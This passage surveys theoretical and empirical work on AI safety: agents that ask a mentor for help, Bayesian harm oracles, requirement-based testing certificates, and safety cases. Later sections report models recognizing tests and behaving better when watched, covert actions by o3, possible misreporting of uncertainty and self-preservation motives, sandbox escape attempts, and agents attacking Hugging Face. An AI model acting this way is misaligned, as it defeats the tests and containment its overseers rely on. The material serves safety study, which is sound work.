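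The guarantee depends on the assumption of local generalization. If every departure from the mentor's action meant certain catastrophe, the agent would have to avoid every error, which Plaut and colleagues prove is impossible even for smooth inputs and a finite VC dimension. They point out that the assumption only has to hold for some numerical representation of situations. The agent need not know this representation in detail, but it does need a measure of distance that fits it. For example, if a file with a backup and one without look almost identical to the agent, either L is enormous or the measure of distance is wrong.

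The result also compares the agent only with its mentor, so it doesn't ensure safe behaviour if the mentor is careless. Plaut and colleagues recommend a mentor who is almost always safe, and suggest that if none exists, it may be better not to use an agent for the task.

### Actions with lasting consequences

That first model compares the agent and the mentor on the same sequence of inputs. This understates the harm an agent does when its mistakes lead it into worse situations, as happens when a learned driving policy's errors compound. A follow-up paper, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025), instead compares the history in which the agent acts with a separate history in which the mentor acts from the same starting point. The agent collects a reward at each step, it cannot return to some states after leaving them, and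 nobody resets the environment after a mistake.

The paper's "Heaven or Hell" problem shows why earlier theories needed strong assumptions. One of two actions leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent has no way to know beforehand which is which. Many theories avoid this problem by assuming that the agent can be reset or can reach any state from any other. Others compare the agent with the best policy from its current state. An agent in Hell acts optimally by that measure, because all its remaining actions are equally bad.

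Plaut and colleagues prove that, under standard online learning assumptions and local generalization, an agent can approach the mentor's average reward while the share of steps with a query goes to zero. The proof has three steps:

- It turns any learner that sees the right answer at every step into one that sees it only when it asks.
- It adds queries in unfamiliar situations, which produces an agent that avoids catastrophe in the sense of the first paper.
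- It shows that any algorithm with this general guarantee also earns nearly as much as the mentor when actions have lasting consequences.

The last step requires no change to the algorithm. The proof of this step separates the reward the agent loses by taking worse actions from the reward it loses by reaching worse states.

As far as Plaut and colleagues know, theirs is the first such guarantee for irreversible worlds with infinitely many states, where the agent may never see the same state twice. The number of steps needed again grows quickly with n. The average shortfall per step shrinks roughly like T^(−1/(2n+2)), so with 10 numbers per state it takes about 10²² steps to fall to a tenth.

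### Recognizing an unfamiliar situation

Benjamin Plaut, the lead author of both papers, focuses his research on how an agent can detect that a situation is unfamiliar and what it should do then. He argues that no training set can cover everything a general agent will meet, and that constant human supervision would be impractical for large numbers of agents. He therefore wants agents to ask for supervision themselves.

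The first question is unsolved even in a video game. In CoinRun, an agent has to collect a coin that is always next to the right-hand wall during training, so the agent can't tell whether the goal is the coin or the wall. In 2024 Tu Trinh, Plaut and colleagues moved the coin and let the agent ask for help. A simple rule, asking after a long time on a level without solving it, worked better than sophisticated methods of detecting unfamiliar inputs. That rule works in a game, but help that came after an irreversible mistake would be too late.

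On the second question, Liaw and Plaut (2026) replace the mentor with a safe fallback, such as doing nothing, and prove that the agent still does as well as possible in the limit, though under stronger assumptions. For language models, the evidence is experimental. Bonagiri and colleagues (2025) found that agents tend to act even when there is danger. Telling them in the prompt that they could quit, and should if they could not rule out harm, raised safety ratings by 0.4 on a 0-to-3 scale and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03.

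All of this assumes that the agent follows the rule for when to ask. Plaut accepts that a misaligned agent would probably misreport its uncertainty, and presents his approach as a way to train agents rather than to catch misaligned ones. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, a paper from the non-profit LawZero, cites arguments that almost any goal gives a system reasons to preserve itself and seek power. An agent with such reasons might avoid asking a question if the answer could stop it.

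### Other rules for when to ask

The oldest alternative is *active learning*, in which the learner chooses its own questions. The agent keeps a list of all the rules that agree with the mentor's answers so far. It acts only if they all recommend the same action, and otherwise asks the mentor. If the correct rule is on the list and the mentor's answers are right, the agent never makes a mistake, even when the distribution changes.

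The agent may have to ask too many questions. If each question eliminates half of the remaining rules, 20 are enough for a million rules. But suppose there are a million kinds of file, and for each kind the list contains a variant of the correct rule that differs only on that kind. Each question about one kind then eliminates only one variant, so the agent needs a million questions. A dangerous rule whose condition almost never fails is hard to eliminate for the same reason. The guarantee against mistakes requires the correct rule to be on the list, and keeping the number of questions manageable requires leaving such variants off it. Local generalization tolerates the variants by assuming that an exception close to known cases does little harm.

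In 2019 Vanessa Kosoy proposed *delegative reinforcement learning*, in which the agent can delegate actions to a mentor. The agent assigns a probability to each of a finite number of hypotheses about how the world works and updates these by Bayes' rule. According to Plaut and colleagues, this agent can end up doing better than its mentor. The guarantee requires that one of the hypotheses is true, and that the mentor never takes an unsafe action and has at least some chance of taking the best one. It also assumes a finite number of states, and the regret bound grows in proportion to that number, so with enough time the agent can ask about every state.

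Yoshua Bengio's proposal in *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds* needs no mentor. It addresses the danger of confidently wrong predictions about harm. A separate program would block an action if a cautious estimate of the probability that it would cause harm is too high. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), by Bengio and his colleagues, derives such estimates from the *posterior*, the probability of each theory of the world given the data.

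If the data are independent and the true theory can be told apart from the others, the true theory eventually has the highest posterior probability. From then on, the theory with the largest product of posterior probability and predicted probability of harm gives an upper limit on the real risk. Its product is at least as large as the true theory's and its posterior is no larger, so its predicted probability of harm must be at least as high.

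When data are not independent, a weaker fact is enough. If the true theory starts with probability w, then with probability at least 1 − δ its posterior always stays above δw. The agent can therefore consider every theory above that level and act on the most pessimistic one. If w is one in a million and δ is 1 per cent, it has to consider every theory with a posterior above 1 in 100 million.

This rule protects against theories that predict harm only in new circumstances, but it can also block harmless actions. Suppose the theory "deleting old files is harmless until the launch" has a posterior of one in a million. It fits all the data from before the launch, so nothing has lowered its probability relative to the theory that deleting them is always harmless. On launch day its posterior is still above the threshold, and the program blocks every deletion until new evidence, which a mentor could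 supply, rules the theory out. The guarantee requires that the true theory's prior probability is not too small and that somebody can compute the posterior. Plaut and colleagues avoided Bayesian methods mainly because such calculations are intractable in complex environments, though they think it is too early to give up on those methods.

### Whether testing can replace a theory of training

Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) argue in *You Are What You Eat* that the field needs to explain why training produces one rule rather than another, even though an agent can ask for help without such an explanation. In their view, trained networks with equal scores behave differently in new situations because they compute their answers in different ways. Current alignment methods, such as fine-tuning on good examples or on human preferences, mostly work by changing the training data, so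 they affect the network's internal structure only indirectly. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues conclude that standard tests cannot provide assurance for widely used general systems, and that safety requires a mathematical theory of how data shape a network's structure and how that structure shapes its behaviour.

Their main theoretical example comes from *singular learning theory*, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed for models such as neural networks. Suppose training could lead to a simple, misaligned solution u or a complex, aligned solution v. After n examples, the logarithm of the Bayesian odds in favour of u is roughly

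n · (loss of v − loss of u) + (c(v) − c(u)) · ln n.

The *local learning coefficient*, c, measures a solution's complexity, and is lower if many nearby settings of the weights work about as well. If v has the lower loss, the first term favours v and grows in proportion to n, while the second favours u, the simpler solution, but grows only logarithmically. If the losses differ by 0.001 and the values of c by 10, u is more probable until n reaches about 117,000. If the losses are equal, as for safe and dangerous rules, more data only make the simpler solution more probable.

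A simple misaligned solution can therefore be the most probable one even if the training data are evidence against it. But the formula describes Bayesian inference with large samples, and SGD does not necessarily find the most probable weights. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues acknowledge this, and report that the theory has nevertheless been a useful guide in experiments. They also discuss the objections that a deeper understanding may be unnecessary or out of reach, and reply that nobody should expect a shallow, empirical understanding to be enough for a technology this dangerous.

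Tests before deployment cannot distinguish between rules that behave differently only after deployment. The proposed theory could help by showing which of these rules training favours. It is not yet a safeguard, because a developer would have to know which misaligned solution to compare with the intended one in order to use the formula.

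## Testing a model against a sample of requirements

Without a theory that predicts which rule training will produce, developers have to judge a model mostly by testing it. They can run only some of the tests that matter, so they need to know what passing those implies about the rest. In October 2026 Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua proposed a mathematical framework for this question, *Aligned-PAC learning*. A system is *aligned* if it does what people actually want. In this framework, alignment means generalizing from the requirements used in training to requirements the system has not encountered.

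### Many requirements instead of one loss

A *requirement* t consists of a loss, a distribution of situations and a threshold τ, the highest acceptable expected loss. A model h meets the requirement when its expected loss over that distribution, rₜ(h), is at most τ.

For a self-driving car, one requirement can measure how closely the car imitates human drivers on ordinary roads, and another how often it collides when it meets a hazard. A third can demand a full stop at stop signs, where imitation is the wrong standard because many people roll through. Take two imaginary models and the first two requirements:

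| Model | Imitation loss on ordinary roads (at most 0.20) | Collision rate in hazards (at most 0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.15 | 0.005 |

Hazards are so rare that A has the lower average loss over all driving, but A fails one requirement and B meets both. A's better imitation cannot make up for its collisions, because lowering a loss that is already below its threshold does not help meet the other requirement.

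Nobody can list every requirement for good driving, so Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua assume a distribution T over requirements. The learner sees n requirements drawn from T, and its goal is a model with the lowest possible

P( rₜ(h) > τₜ ), where t comes from T.

This is the chance that the model fails a randomly drawn requirement. If each of the two requirements has probability 1/2 under T, the chance is 1/2 for A and 0 for B. The rarity of hazards on real roads no longer matters, because the designer of T can give the hazard requirement any weight.

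To measure how far success in training overstates success in general, they use the average squared violation,

R(h; Q) = E[ max(rₜ(h) − τₜ, 0)² ], where t comes from Q.

The *mis-alignment gap* is R(h; T) minus the same average over the training requirements. If the developer of model A trained it only on the ordinary-road requirement, its training violation is 0. Its violation under T is ½ · 0.49², or about 0.12, so the gap is also about 0.12. A small gap alone does not show that a model meets its requirements, since a model that violates every requirement equally badly has a gap of zero.

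### Estimating the gap

The simplest way to estimate the gap is to draw N fresh requirements from T and N from the training list, test the model on k fresh examples of each, and subtract one average from the other. To estimate it within ε = 0.05 with 95 per cent confidence, the first theorem of Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua requires 14,023 fresh requirements and 20 examples per requirement, or about 561,000 examples across both samples. The number of requirements grows as 1/ε² and the examples per requirement as 1/ε, so the total grows as 1/ε³.

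A single example per requirement is not enough because it gives a biased estimate of the squared violation. Suppose the loss is a fair coin toss, 0 or 1, and the threshold is 1/2. The model just meets this requirement, so the true violation is 0. But the average of k tosses is often above 1/2, and averages below 1/2 count as 0, so they do not offset those above. The measured squared violation is therefore 1/(8k) on average, and testing more requirements does not reduce this bias.

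A second estimator assesses most requirements roughly and a few precisely. It first scores many requirements with one example each. Then, for k = 2, 4, 8 and so on, it draws k examples from a fresh requirement, computes the score on all of them, and subtracts the average of the scores on the two halves. The average of this difference estimates how much the bias falls when the sample doubles, so adding up the average differences corrects most of the bias in the one-example scores. The errors of the two halves largely cancel, so each doubling of k cuts the bound on the variance to a quarter while only doubling the number of examples per requirement. The larger samples therefore need few repetitions, and the total number of examples now grows like 1/ε².

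With the constants in the proof, the second estimator needs fewer examples than the first only when ε is below about 0.0015. At ε = 0.05, it needs about 17 million examples, thirty times as many as the first.

No method can improve on 1/ε² by more than a constant factor, in either requirements or examples. Suppose the model always meets some requirements in T and completely fails the rest, and training happened to include only requirements it meets. The gap then equals the share of requirements it fails. Estimating that share is like estimating the bias of a coin, even if the evaluator knows the exact loss on each sampled requirement. A million examples from 20 requirements therefore provide only 20 observations for estimating it.

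The squared violation is also hard to interpret. A model that exceeds every threshold by 20 percentage points has an average squared violation of 0.04, so an estimate with a margin of 0.05 cannot reliably distinguish it from a model that meets every requirement.

### A certificate from 600 requirements

Developers usually want to know only that the model seriously violates few requirements. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua give a pass-or-fail test for this. The evaluator draws requirements from T, tests the model on a few fresh examples of each, and accepts the model only if its average loss on each sampled requirement is within the threshold.

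Suppose the evaluator wants to rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, that the model exceeds the threshold by more than 0.1 on more than 1 per cent of requirements. The theorem then calls for 35 examples of each of 600 requirements, or 21,000 in all.

If the model violates a requirement by more than 0.1, then by Hoeffding's inequality the requirement passes on 35 examples with probability at most exp(−2 · 35 · 0.1²), which is just under one half. If such requirements make up more than 1 per cent of T, each draw exposes a violation with probability at least 0.5 per cent, so the chance that all 600 draws pass is at most 0.995^600, or 4.9 per cent. This is the zero-failure bound for cars, with twice as many trials because each test catches a violation only about half the time.

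The test is efficient because it does not have to judge every requirement correctly, but it can reject good models. Suppose every requirement permits a failure rate of 20 per cent, so that the model may fail at most 7 of the 35 examples. A model with a true failure rate of 10 per cent exceeds that limit by chance on about 2 per cent of requirements, so it has almost no chance of passing all 600. A model with a true rate of 5 per cent passes all 600 about 85 per cent of the time. With 350 examples per requirement, ten times as many, the model with the 10 per cent rate would nearly always pass too.

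A margin of 0.1 is also too coarse for dangerous failures. If the hazard requirement permits collisions in 1 per cent of hazards, the theorem does not guarantee that the test will detect a rate of 10 per cent. A margin of 0.001 would take about 347,000 examples per requirement. Testing for yes-or-no failures takes fewer examples if the evaluator is willing to set the threshold to zero and reject the model after a single failure. Then 693 examples are enough to detect a failure rate above 0.1 per cent at least half the time.

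The 95 per cent figure limits how often bad models pass, but it is not the chance that an accepted model is good. Suppose nine in ten of a developer's candidate models are bad, and 5 per cent of the bad ones and half of the good ones pass. Then nearly half of the accepted models are bad.

### Why these proofs need neither uniform convergence nor stability

All these results hold for any model because the developer fixes the model before the evaluator draws any requirements. The held-out test of a finished spam filter works for the same reason. Uniform convergence and stability matter only when the model depends on the sample.

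Training on requirements is different, because the model then depends on them. Mathematically, a requirement can be treated as a single example and its violation as the loss. If the learner knows its exact expected loss on every requirement it has seen, this is an instance of the general learning problem that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues studied in 2010, so their theorem applies. Models that do well on unseen requirements are learnable, at one rate for every T, exactly when some asymptotic ERM is stable under replacing one requirement. Nobody has shown that training a large model has this property.

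Uniform convergence holds for any finite class, by the union bound, but the guarantee can need a very large number of requirements. For models that fit into 8,000 bits, a learned model that meets all of about 111,000 training requirements will, with 95 per cent confidence, fail at most 5 per cent of all requirements. For models with 7 billion weights at 2 bits each, the same formula gives about 194 billion training requirements. The corresponding bound for language models was useful because there are more than a trillion training tokens, but somebody has to write each requirement.

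Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua leave open how many training requirements are enough for realistic models and learners. A model that can memorize random labels might also learn to satisfy each training requirement separately, and then its success in training would be little evidence that it satisfies other requirements.

### Training a model to meet every requirement

A learner can provably meet the requirements it has seen, under two assumptions. Ordinary training on the average loss is unsuitable because it lets a gain on one requirement offset a violation of another. Training directly on the number of failed requirements does not work with SGD, just as training on a count of misfiled messages does not.

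Their method, *proxy-boosting*, trains many models in turn. Every requirement starts with the same weight. In each round, the developer trains a model to minimize the weighted average loss, tests it on at least one fresh example of each requirement, and multiplies each requirement's weight by

exp( η · (measured loss − τ) ).

The weights are then scaled to add up to 1. With η = 0.05, if the trained model behaves like model A, the ratio of the hazard requirement's weight to the ordinary-road requirement's weight rises by about 3 per cent a round and doubles in about 24 rounds. A requirement that stayed violated would eventually dominate the average, and training would have to satisfy it. The final product is a mixture that picks one of the trained models at random for each drive.

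The first assumption is that some model in the class meets practically every requirement by a margin γ. This fails if two requirements conflict, for example if the car cannot be both cautious enough for one and quick enough for the other. The second assumption is that, for every weighting that comes up, training finds a model whose weighted expected loss is within ξ of the lowest possible, with ξ smaller than γ. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua point out that this is stronger than reducing the training loss, and they do not claim that SGD always achieves it.

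If ρ = γ − ξ is the remaining margin, the mixture meets all n training requirements with probability at least 1 − δ after

32 · ln((n + 1)/δ) / ρ²

rounds. For 600 requirements, ρ = 0.1 and 95 per cent confidence, that is about 30,000 rounds, each with its own training run. This is feasible for a small classifier but not for a large language model.

The guarantee also applies only to the average over the mixture. If 99 of 100 models collide in 1 per cent of hazards and the last one collides in all of them, the average is 1.99 per cent. The mixture would satisfy a limit of 2 per cent, even though the car would collide in every hazard on one drive in a hundred. The developer would still have to test the mixture on fresh requirements to make a claim about unseen ones.

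### Choosing a good answer from several

*Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (Hanneke, Wang and Xu, 2026) settles the learning question for a narrower problem. A language model writes k candidate answers to each prompt, and each candidate is good with probability at least γ. An unknown rule, the *reward function*, determines which answers are good, and the learner knows only a class of rules that contains it. The learner must learn to pick a good candidate, using example prompts whose candidates are all marked good or bad.

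They define the *alignment dimension* of this class using pairs of answers, where both answers in a pair respond to the same prompt. The class *shatters* a set of pairs if, for every way of choosing one winner from each pair, some reward function in the class marks all the winners as good and all the losers as bad. The alignment dimension is the number of pairs in the largest shattered set, and the problem is learnable exactly when this number is finite.

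One of their examples fits a medical chatbot. Suppose it can either refer the user to a doctor, which is always acceptable, or answer directly, which may be good for any subset of prompts and bad for the rest. The class of reward functions then has infinite VC dimension, and ERM can fail because it may return a reward function that approves direct answers to every prompt missing from the training data. Yet the alignment dimension is 0, and the learner needs no data. It picks a referral if the candidates include one. Otherwise every candidate is the direct answer, and since a large enough set of candidates almost certainly includes a good one, the direct answer is almost certainly good. The problem is therefore learnable without uniform convergence, like averaging with missing coordinates, and the learner is perfectly stable because it ignores its data.

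In general, Hanneke and colleagues train a program to compare two answers, then hold a tournament among the candidates. If the program correctly judges every pair of one good and one bad answer, each good answer beats all the bad ones. A bad answer can beat only other bad ones, so it has fewer wins than any good answer and cannot come first. With γ = 0.2, 19 candidates include a good one at least 97.5 per cent of the time. The number of training prompts needed grows roughly in proportion to both the alignment dimension and k².

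This theorem covers both learning and testing, while the theory of requirements does not yet cover both for expressive models. But the theorem deals with only one notion of a good answer and with prompts from a single distribution. It also assumes that every answer is either good or bad and that the class contains the true reward function. Its guarantee covers only the choice among answers that the language model already generates.

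### Using the same tests again

A developer whose model fails the certificate will want to change the model and try again. The 600 requirements are then a reused test set, so Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua warn that the developer needs further independent evaluation or an analysis that accounts for the selection.

Using fresh requirements for every attempt does not entirely solve the problem. If each bad version has a 5 per cent chance of passing, at least one of 20 bad versions passes 64 per cent of the time. The developer can keep the overall chance below 5 per cent by allowing half of it for the first attempt, a quarter for the second and so on. Each attempt then needs about 139 more requirements than the one before, and the twentieth needs about 3,400. Repeated testing is therefore feasible, but only with a steady supply of new requirements.

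Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua suggest that an AI agent could write the requirements. A fixed program with independent random choices would define a distribution T over requirements, so the theorems would apply. They also note that such a generator might share the blind spots of the model it tests, and that it could produce many near-duplicates while leaving important matters untested. If 900 of 1,000 equally likely requirements concern braking, a car can be certified while failing several of the few that concern pedestrians.

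*Preventing Undesirable Behavior of Intelligent Machines* (Philip Thomas and colleagues, 2019) introduced *Seldonian algorithms*, which build a single independent test into the learner. The user specifies the constraints and an acceptable failure probability δ for each. The algorithm uses part of the data to select a candidate model and the rest to test whether the candidate satisfies the constraints. If the test does not provide enough confidence that it does, the algorithm returns "no solution found" instead of a model. One application predicted students' grades while limiting the difference between the average errors for men and women.

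This guarantee covers each named constraint, whereas the certificate allows the model to violate up to 1 per cent of T without identifying which requirements it violates. A Seldonian test is therefore better for dangers that somebody can name in advance, such as hitting pedestrians. It does not help with constraints that the user forgot to list, though a random sample from T might reveal them. A learner that always returns "no solution found" also satisfies the guarantee, so evidence of safety must again come with evidence that the learner is useful.

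### Models that recognize a test

The certificate assumes that the model behaves the same way in a test as in use. A model that can tell the two apart may behave differently, in which case the test itself creates a distribution shift. Suppose a model fails in 20 per cent of situations in use, but recognizes 58 per cent of the test situations as tests and behaves well in those. Its measured failure rate would be 8.4 per cent on average, which is within a limit of 10 per cent. Adding more test examples would only measure the 8.4 per cent more precisely.

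Language models do recognize tests. In September 2025 Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, found that in 58 per cent of cases Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned in its reasoning that it might be in a test, compared with 22 per cent for the earlier Claude Opus 4.1. These figures omit cases where a model recognized a test but did not write that down, and they do not show that the model would have behaved worse if it had not suspected a test.

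An experiment by Apollo Research and OpenAI from the same month is relevant to that second point. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* reports that training reduced the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's model o3 in their tests from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent. It also reports evidence that awareness of being tested made covert actions less likely, so part of the improvement may not carry over to ordinary use.

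### Is the number of unsafe answers unpredictable?

Spelda and Stritecky (2025), in *Unpredictability of AI Alignment Is Not Always Bad for AI Safety*, argue that anyone's ability to predict a model's answers is limited. They treat writing a safe response, token by token, as a prediction game and ask how many mistakes the model might make. If the class of safe responses is known, its Littlestone dimension gives the best possible bound on that number. Manurangsi and Rubinstein showed in 2017 that no program can approximate the Littlestone dimension to within a constant factor in polynomial time, assuming certain logic problems are as hard as computer scientists believe.

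Spelda and Stritecky conclude that a user who can only send prompts and look up which tokens belong to which safe response cannot predict the number of mistakes. They see an advantage in this because attackers face the same difficulty. They call this *safety symmetry* and suggest keeping the safe responses private to preserve it.

The hardness result is sound, but it shows only that no fast program works for every class, which doesn't mean that the class of any actual model is hard. A rough upper bound on the Littlestone dimension is also easy to find. A learner that always goes with the majority of the remaining responses eliminates at least half of them with each mistake, so a class of a million safe responses has a dimension of at most 20. Most importantly, an evaluator doesn't need this number to find out how often a model fails, and the certificate with 600 requirements doesn't use it.

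Attackers also don't need to calculate a mistake bound, since one harmful answer is enough for them. Spelda and Stritecky's experiments consist of a handful of prompts about the Littlestone dimension. In one of them, a false hint made GPT-4o give a misleading answer. Spelda and Stritecky accept that attacks remain possible, and regard the unpredictability as a reason for empirical testing.

### What OpenAI counts as evidence

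AI companies have begun to organize their evidence in *safety cases*, a practice that comes from safety-critical industries. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposes that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any reinforcement learning run with a frontier model. OpenAI describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it is difficult to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

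The recommended measures mostly concern the training process and the model's surroundings. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, they include checking the training data, penalizing models that exploit flaws in their tests, storing records of agents' actions where nobody can alter them, and monitoring runs with systems that can pause them automatically. The guidelines also advise developers to attack their own *sandboxes*, the closed environments in which models train, to find ways out. They cover only reinforcement learning, not deployment.

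One recommendation is that developers should track whether models recognize tests, and set levels at which this blocks further progress. This comes close to a requirement in the sense of Aligned-PAC, because it amounts to a loss with a threshold. It also addresses the assumption on which all the other behavioural tests depend. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that by November the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could advance from research to internal use and then to release. A review that can stop a model resembles a Seldonian algorithm returning "no solution found", but it has no stated failure probability.

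A team of strong models searching for a way out of a sandbox is much more likely to find a rare weakness than 600 random draws are. But because the team's attacks are not a random sample, no theorem converts a failed search into a limit on the failure rate. Still, a sandbox that contains a model protects people even if the model recognizes every test. OpenAI relies heavily on containment during training because it cannot yet fully rely on alignment. After its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, it stopped relying on sandboxing alone and now monitors its frontier models in most of their uses.
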